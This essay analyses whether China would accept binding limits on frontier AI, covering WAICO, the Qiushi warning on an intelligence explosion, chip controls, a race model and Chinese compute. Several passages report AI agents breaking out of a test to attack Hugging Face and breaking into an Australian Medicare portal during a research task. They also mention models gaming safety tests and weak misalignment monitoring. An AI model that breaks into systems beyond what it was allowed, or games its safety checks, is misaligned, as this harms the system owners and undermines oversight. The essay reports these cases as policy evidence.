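China's main proposals contain no binding limit on frontier AI, although American opponents of a treaty often assume that Beijing wants one. The proposals are mostly about wider access to the technology, more influence for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Chinese officials and scholars also have their own security objections, several of which would apply to any regime based on controlling chips.

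### What Beijing has proposed

The fullest statement of China's official position is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of a Shanghai conference on 26 July. Most of its 13 points concern spreading AI, for example by building data centres, sharing data and supporting open-source software. Only one is mainly about safety, and it recommends risk assessments, testing systems and shared information about threats. The plan does not mention superintelligence or military AI.

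The plan would not bind anyone. It "calls for", "encourages" and "supports" measures, without thresholds, inspections or penalties. It encourages leading AI countries to set up platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments, a modest idea that could still be useful to a later treaty. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need something similar before an American regulator could rely on a Chinese test.

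China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards office in China. Fudan University (2026) names Vietnam, Iran and Georgia among the countries that signed on 31 July. Neither the United States nor the Netherlands was a founder, so WAICO could not run a chip-based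 regime.

WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, but the organization's announced aims do not include limits on what members may build. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the aims as international cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and ethical AI. SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Such guidelines would not be legally binding.

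The day after the signing, Chinese ministries issued their own plan for international cooperation. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Addressed to all countries | None |
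| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN members | None; they study and discuss AI |
| WAICO agreement | 29 founders and at least 8 later members | A treaty, but with no announced limit on AI |
| Chinese ministries' cooperation plan | China | None for other countries |

Beijing wants the UN to be the "main channel" for international rules. This suits China because it has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. It would have neither advantage in a group of chip suppliers. WAICO fits awkwardly with this preference because it is separate from the UN and based in Shanghai. China responds that WAICO follows the principles of the UN Charter.

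A two-member council of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would give China far more power than the UN could, but it would be hard to reconcile with China's promise to speak for developing countries. Two scholars in Shanghai, 苏 and 贾 (2025), also object to the thinking behind it. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), they argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in how it works and affects the world, and that treating it as a new Cold War between two powers ignores everyone else. Beijing itself is more flexible, and in 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on AI talks between their governments without waiting for the UN.

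### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an unusually grave warning under the name Qing Yuan (青原). In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and could even threaten human survival, during an intelligence explosion, which usually means a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human ability.

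The warning is one sentence in a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and mistakes by military AI. It attracted attention because it appeared in Qiushi. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that people generally treat what appears there as a political guideline for the Party. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

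Articles in Qiushi do not all have the same authority. In April the journal published a piece by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who could speak for part of the government. The November article was signed "Qing Yuan", with no official post given, so some readers take it as the journal's own view.

The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, can mean a looser "intelligence burst", as jacquesthibs points out. Qing Yuan may have meant rapid progress in general rather than AI that improves itself, but the words about human survival are clear either way.

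The article's recommendations are a better guide to policy, and they are cautious. Qing Yuan wants countries to draw safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but does not say where the lines should be or who would enforce them. Qing Yuan also opposes imposing a single regulatory model on every country, which is roughly what a worldwide compute ceiling would do, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The recommendations do not include a slowdown.

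Earlier Party publications had been much more relaxed about AI itself. In May, Yu (2026) stressed that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for China, in a Qiushi article titled *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and Competitive Landscape"). In June, a contributor to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?"), published in the Party journal 红旗文稿, described AI as a tool without a will of its own.

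Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"), 钟言 (2026) wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

This fear had appeared on the website, and the November article put it in the printed journal. Eleven days later, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") repeated the passage, so the editors evidently stood by it. This is good evidence that the Party now lets its writers discuss human extinction openly, but much weaker evidence that China would accept a limit on its own models.

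### Chip controls and rules made while China is behind

Washington presents its chip controls as a defence measure, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold the whole country back. Beijing has some reason to think so, because three weeks before the controls began in October 2022, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

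青原 accuses unnamed countries of stretching the idea of national security, breaking up the AI supply chain with repeated export controls, and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. The Chinese government has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News.

Beijing may therefore see a proposal to slow AI as another attempt at containment. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he wanted cooperation with China on the pace of AI, but he also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook".

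The accusation fits Amodei's plan well, since he wanted to preserve the American lead. It partly fits Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which China would probably have to meet standards others wrote. It fits the draft by Scher and colleagues much less, because American companies would have to stop too.

China also fears that early rules would make its second place permanent. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. Qing Yuan applies a similar argument to poorer countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. These figures support Kenya's or Bolivia's case better than China's, because China is the world's second AI power.

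China's record on nuclear arms control suggests that the objection is more than rhetoric. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992, long after it had built its own bomb. In 2020 it refused to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller. A Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

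A low ceiling on training runs, applied equally to both countries, would meet that condition for models, though the United States would keep its larger stock of chips. A treaty that froze each country at its present level would not meet it at all.

### Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres

Neither the Action Plan nor the Qiushi article mentions foreign inspectors, but both emphasise national sovereignty. China's security officials have also shown that they are suspicious of outsiders. Chen Yixin's April article listed foreign subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers among six threats to the country, according to Trivium China (2026). China revised its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, which could easily include an inspector's notes on a large data centre.

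The inspectors would learn how many advanced chips China had and where it kept them. They might also find chips that had been brought in despite American export controls, which would help Washington trace the smugglers. The locations would be especially sensitive if governments adopted deterrence by sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, because a register of declared facilities could be used to choose targets in China or the United States.

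China is also suspicious of controls built into chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Belfield's proposal would openly build into chips much of what Beijing feared.

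Despite these objections, China might still accept some inspections. It has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. Beijing would accept inspectors from an international body more easily than American officials. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require more than the chemical convention does, because both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs.

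### Dependence on supplies that a rival can cut off

Chip coalitions expect to attract China by offering it foreign chips, but many Chinese strategists regard dependence on those chips as the problem. In his April article, Chen Yixin warned of "chokepoint threats" as major powers competed over minerals, energy and shipping routes. Yang Jianlei made a similar point about AI in 红旗文稿, admitting that China had not fundamentally escaped foreign control over high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominated the main software used to build AI.

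Yang believes outside pressure can help China by forcing it to develop its own chips and software. He also thinks the country could find a more efficient approach than what he calls the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. In his view, China's main strengths are plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of factories in which to apply AI.

American policy on chip exports can change quickly. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. A treaty might make supplies steadier, but China would still have to trust the countries that shipped the chips. The coalition could reassure Beijing by delivering several years' worth in advance, but China could then leave the treaty and keep the chips, which would shorten its breakout time.

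### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, computing clusters and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, often over many steps. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreign customers could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through papers or open-source releases. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

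The draft makes China's principled objection to export controls less convincing, because China evidently accepts that a government may withhold AI technology when it has something worth protecting. Exactly one month later, Qing Yuan complained in Qiushi about other countries' unilateral controls.

Beijing can reply that its rules are milder. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models, while American controls keep China from buying the best chips at all. The commerce ministry also said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Washington says its controls prevent misuse too, so the two governments disagree largely about who should restrict the technology and how much.

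The draft is partly encouraging for a binding regime. Treaty members would have to stop their companies from giving restricted technology to non-parties, and China is building a licensing system that could do this. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But China now uses the system to control exports, and does not place a matching limit on what its companies may build at home.

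### Why Beijing might want global rules

Some prominent Chinese scientists fear advanced AI. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"; 彭 and 曾, 2026), a dialogue published in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, discusses how to keep competition from ending in disaster. In it, Zeng Yi (曾毅), who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for an efficient international institution able to enforce its decisions. He said he would rather slow down a little than lead humanity into irreversible danger. His proposal is much closer to a binding regime than anything in the Action Plan.

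In a joint statement at a meeting in London in April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists also warned that groups with limited technical skill might gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They urged governments to work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse.

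China's government also worries about AI, but often about a different danger. In a September essay, intelligence chief Chen Yixin listed six main risks, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that he feared hostile uses of AI against China's institutions and ideology. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing is less immediately afraid of rogue AI than of people using AI to tear society apart. A government with those priorities could sincerely want rules against cyberattacks and foreign propaganda without wanting to stop superintelligence.

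State media also have a political reason to publicise accidents, because the coverage makes American companies look reckless. The state television report *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A Turning Point for US–China AI?") (卢, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government system. The July commentary on Qiushi's website criticised the American approach for paying too little attention to safety. The incidents were real, but the coverage does not show how willing Beijing would be to restrain Chinese companies.

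Chinese companies give another reason for doubt. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Chinese AI companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If the government shares that view, it has little reason to give up much to prevent superintelligence.

Dodge and Hochberg take the more cynical view that China wants arms control so that the United States slows down while China cheats. China would certainly gain time from an American pause. But if this were its main aim, it should have welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, or at least proposed a version that limited the American lead. It rejected the call, and its Action Plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". China's public diplomacy has so far aimed much more at getting chips and knowledge than at capping American training runs.

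There is better evidence that China wants to lead the institutions that write the rules. It proposed WAICO, secured the headquarters for Shanghai and recruited mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its offers of data, computing power and open-source AI give those countries practical reasons to join. *China's AI Strategy*, by Di Dongsheng, describes open-source AI as a way to draw the Global South into China's orbit, and compares it to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Di is an academic and does not speak for the government, but the policy he describes closely resembles what China is doing.

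China can want to lead and still be sincere in its concern, just as the United States has often led institutions whose purposes it believed in. But its ambition affects which agreements it would accept. Beijing would probably find guidelines drafted in Shanghai attractive, because they would increase its influence while requiring little of it. A chip coalition that admitted China only after it passed an American-designed test would demand much of it and give it little influence. Founding membership with an equal vote would give Beijing the status it wants, but it would also have to admit inspectors and give up frontier models, and it has not offered to do either in its public proposals.

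## Whether shared danger outweighs the loss of an advantage

A government has reason to limit its own AI only if it fears the race more than losing it. Trump and Johnson talk mainly about losing, and Beijing seems to have a similar worry when it objects to being held in second place. Supporters of a halt think both governments underestimate the danger of the race itself. An example with invented numbers shows how much of this dispute is about logic and how much is about the size of the danger.

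### A two-state example

Suppose two states can each race towards superintelligence, in the older and narrower sense of the word, or hold back. The values here are illustrative:

- A state that leads alone gains 10.
- A state that is beaten loses 10.
- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- A catastrophe costs each of them 100.

If both race, they have equal chances of winning. Any race, whether one state runs or two, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*.

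If the rival holds back, a state that races gets 10 when nothing goes wrong and −100 when something does. If *p* is the probability that something goes wrong, the state gets 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, or 10 − 110*p*. Holding back would give it 0, so racing is better when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

If the rival races, a state that also races has equal chances of +10 and −10 if there is no catastrophe. These cancel out, so its average payoff is −100*p*. A state that holds back loses if there is no catastrophe, so its average is −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or −10 − 90*p*. This is worse than racing unless catastrophe is certain, because holding back gives up any chance of winning without preventing the catastrophe.

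| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Racing is always better |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90% |
| 15% | −6.5 | −15 | −23.5 | 57% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 10% |

When *p* is below 9%, the example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off holding back. Above 9%, it is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but still races if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma. By contrast, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, titled their model *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial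 General Intelligence*. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), concludes that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The last column of the table, calculated as (1 − *p*)/(10*p*), shows how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it will hold back itself. When *p* is just above the threshold, the state must be nearly certain. When *p* is 50%, it would hold back even if it thought its rival was 90% likely to cheat. Inspections would therefore matter most to governments that were only moderately afraid.

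An official who puts *p* at 2% and a campaigner who puts it at 30% could accept all of this arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions about a treaty. They might also disagree about how bad losing the race would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If losing the race were as bad as catastrophe, the threshold in the example would stay at 9%, but the confidence needed at *p* = 15% would rise from 57% to 88%.

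### What the example leaves out

The example assumes two equally strong states, but the United States is ahead. If it had an 80% chance of winning when both raced, the race would be worth 6 − 106*p* to it, and it would prefer racing to a joint halt if *p* was below about 6%. The race would be worth −6 − 94*p* to China, which would prefer the halt at any level of danger. This fits Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that the leader loses most from a shared limit.

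The example also leaves out any option between racing and stopping. Suppose safety measures and a slower pace cut *p* from 10% to 5% without changing anyone's chance of winning. The United States would then average +0.7, compared with −4.6 in an unrestricted race and 0 in a halt, so it would prefer the slower race. China would average −10.7, which is better than its −15.4 in an unrestricted race but much worse than a halt. Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping the American lead resembles this slower race. China's expected loss is one reason Beijing might dislike it, although Beijing has not asked for a halt either.

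A race may also be less dangerous when only one state is in it, because a developer with no close rival can take more time over safety. If a lone racer in the example ran half the danger of a two-way race, trust would no longer matter, because each state's best choice would be the same whatever the other did. Each would race if the two-way danger were below about 18%, and hold back if it were higher, because stopping alone would halve the danger.

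Trust becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. If a state had five rivals and thought each was independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several developers determines the result for everyone. This is one reason supporters of a treaty care so much about denying chips to the rest of the world.

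Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a more realistic model with a leader and a follower. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. A state that pauses runs no such risk and can still get there first, but is less likely to. The results depend on how much worse catastrophe is than winning is good. For equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply these ranges:

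| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust decides |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

Human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning the race is good, so a government that believed the risk was 15% should pause even if no other state does. In the simple example, a state never has reason to pause alone, because doing so means it can't win and doesn't make the race safer.

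The same model also supports a concern raised by opponents of a halt. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, it would pause on its own once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower would keep racing until catastrophe was 3.6 times as bad. Between those figures, the leader would pause and the follower would try to overtake it, which is what many Americans expect China to do.

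Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out a good deal. In it, each state chooses only once and the race ends when one wins, although in reality the loser might still build a dangerous system of its own. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas an American president has to consider an election every four years.

### What the evidence says about the danger

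No experiment measures *p*. The closest substitutes are the safety assessments that companies publish about their own models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

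METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then reviewed the assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

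The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The more serious limitation for a treaty is that the review covers the models of July 2026, while *p* concerns much stronger ones. If the 2026 models were safe mainly because they were weak, their safety is little evidence that stronger models will be safe.

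The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. A Chinese official estimating the danger from American AI would have far less evidence.

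In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why better access would not settle the matter. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead.

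Real accidents provide evidence that doesn't depend on artificial tests. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the public reporting page gave the model a way to make the server run the model's instructions without an account or password, and that the model reached four government systems in all. The government says the model opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

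The direct harm seems to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had accessed personal records. OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September.

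The delay is more worrying. OpenAI did not discover the breach until mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, and it told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Albanese complained that this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The breach is good evidence that an AI with an ordinary task may break into a computer to complete it, and that its developer may not notice for two months. It is weak evidence about *p*, because people with very different estimates would have expected a breach like this. Someone who puts *p* at 2% can point out that the damage was slight and that OpenAI eventually found the problem, while someone who puts it at 50% can reply that a more capable system would have done more damage and hidden it better.

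Surveys do not settle the question either, because their answers fall on both sides of the example's 9% threshold. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as permanently losing control. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The threshold also depends on invented payoffs, and valuing catastrophe at −1,000 instead of −100 would lower it to 1%. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% figure on these surveys, which they warn are highly uncertain.

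### Which danger analysts fear more

Rendall and colleagues think the race is the greater danger. They expect it to raise *p*, because building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. The race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. They also see a risk of war, since either government might attack to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, and the dispute over Taiwan could become more dangerous. So a reader who finds rogue AI far-fetched might still put *p* well above zero.

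Others in both the United States and China see the danger as shared. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said there was a growing need for cooperation. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) argues that most AI risk, unlike a nuclear arsenal, does not stay in known places under a few governments' control.

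Some people who think a slower America is the greater danger also take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. He argued that it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious argument if a race with one clear leader is safer than a close one.

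Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States succeeded and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

After prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

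Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and think American companies that stand to gain from the idea of a race have done much to spread it. Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence, but it does not show that China has a national programme to build it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the rival in the example is already holding back, and the United States should do the same once *p* passes 9%. They also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

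The political scientist James Fearon questions how much a state would lose by coming second in an AI race. He argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If so, the state that came second could still deter an attack, and would have less to fear from holding back. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare such predictions to gorillas' guesses about how humans might defeat them.

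Even a very frightened government has to guess how frightened its rival is. A state that puts *p* at 30% should still race if it expects its rival to race because the rival puts *p* at 2%. The Qiushi article's warning about human survival therefore gives Washington some reason to think Beijing might hold back, while Trump's public dismissal of such warnings gives Beijing a reason to expect the United States to race.

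## How far China could advance without the controlled resources

If a regime left China out and its members expected China to race to develop AI, they would have to hold it back by restricting its access to chips. This would work only if China could not get far on its own. Chinese AI chips are about four years behind American ones, but the best Chinese models are only months behind, which at first seems contradictory.

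### The chips China can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. Huawei will therefore supply roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind until 2030.

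Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even under generous assumptions about its factories. In December 2025 the market research firm TrendForce described a projection in which Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027. Its computing power relative to Nvidia's still drops from 5% to 2%, because Nvidia's grows faster.

Those percentages matter a great deal for keeping the United States ahead, but less for international rules meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. For that purpose, China's total computing power matters more, and it is rising quickly.

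High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, according to Epoch AI. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making this memory in volume in November. Huawei sells chips with memory under its own brand but does not name the supplier. The processors are less of a problem. An older forecast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. SMIC also has to make phone chips, but the gap between that capacity and 1.5 million finished AI chips suggests that withholding memory hurts Huawei more than limiting its access to foundries does.

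China also lacks the EUV lithography machines that make the densest chips. SMIC uses an older kind of machine, which has to expose some layers of a chip several times. This costs more, ruins more chips and still doesn't fit as many transistors into the same space. Somala and Bye think China probably won't have advanced machines of its own until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production, although Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that the method works.

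Huawei is trying to compensate for its weaker chips by making them larger and connecting more of them. Its planned systems will link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72 within one rack. Chips that are far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly, so adding more chips cannot fully make up for their weakness. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but it won't do so in its Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly will.

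### How much computing China already has

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the computing capacity of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, though they think anything from 36,000 to 141,000 is plausible. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

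Horinger is small by that comparison but large enough to worry a treaty's drafters. Under the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about the size of today's frontier runs, needs 6,300 H100s for a year. Horinger could finish such a run in about four weeks if it did nothing else.

By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. Cottier and Bye rate each at 0.76 of an H100, or about 690,000 H100-equivalents in total. Only some of this is evidence of what China can make alone. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights took Huawei's chips apart and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. A complete embargo would cut off such parts, but Huawei would keep the chips it had already built.

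China would have little trouble housing more chips if it could get them. It has over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity, more than 40% of the United States' 56 gigawatts, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But only about 10% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to China, while 72% went to the United States, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Much of China's capacity serves ordinary websites and would need better cooling for AI, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips, rather than of electricity or buildings, holds China back.

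### What American controls have stopped

Four years of American export controls show what happens when China can't buy advanced chips freely. The Trump administration loosened the controls by deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 with a 25% tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, notes that an H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China.

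Few orders followed. In February 2026 Nvidia said that it had not yet earned anything from licensed H200 sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Beijing had been pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that by June Huawei and a smaller rival, Cambricon, were on course to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers while Nvidia retreated. This is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to attract China with chips, because the Chinese government passed up better chips than its own companies could make, apparently to guarantee those companies customers.

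Smugglers also brought unlicensed chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled AI chips arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, that is around 5,000 chips, so one small company was dealing in nearly enough chips for a frontier training run.

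Renting chips abroad was legal and easier than smuggling them. A Chinese company could, for instance, pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training on Nvidia chips that never entered China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began studying this practice after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China Gets Round US Sanctions through the Cloud") cites an estimate from the South China Morning Post that rented foreign computing would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2026 output would equal about 750,000 H100s if its chips average half an H100 each. China may therefore have been renting more computing power than Huawei, its leading chip designer, could add in a year.

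| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10²⁶ operations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 13 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024, middle estimate | 140,000 if all were H100s | 22 |
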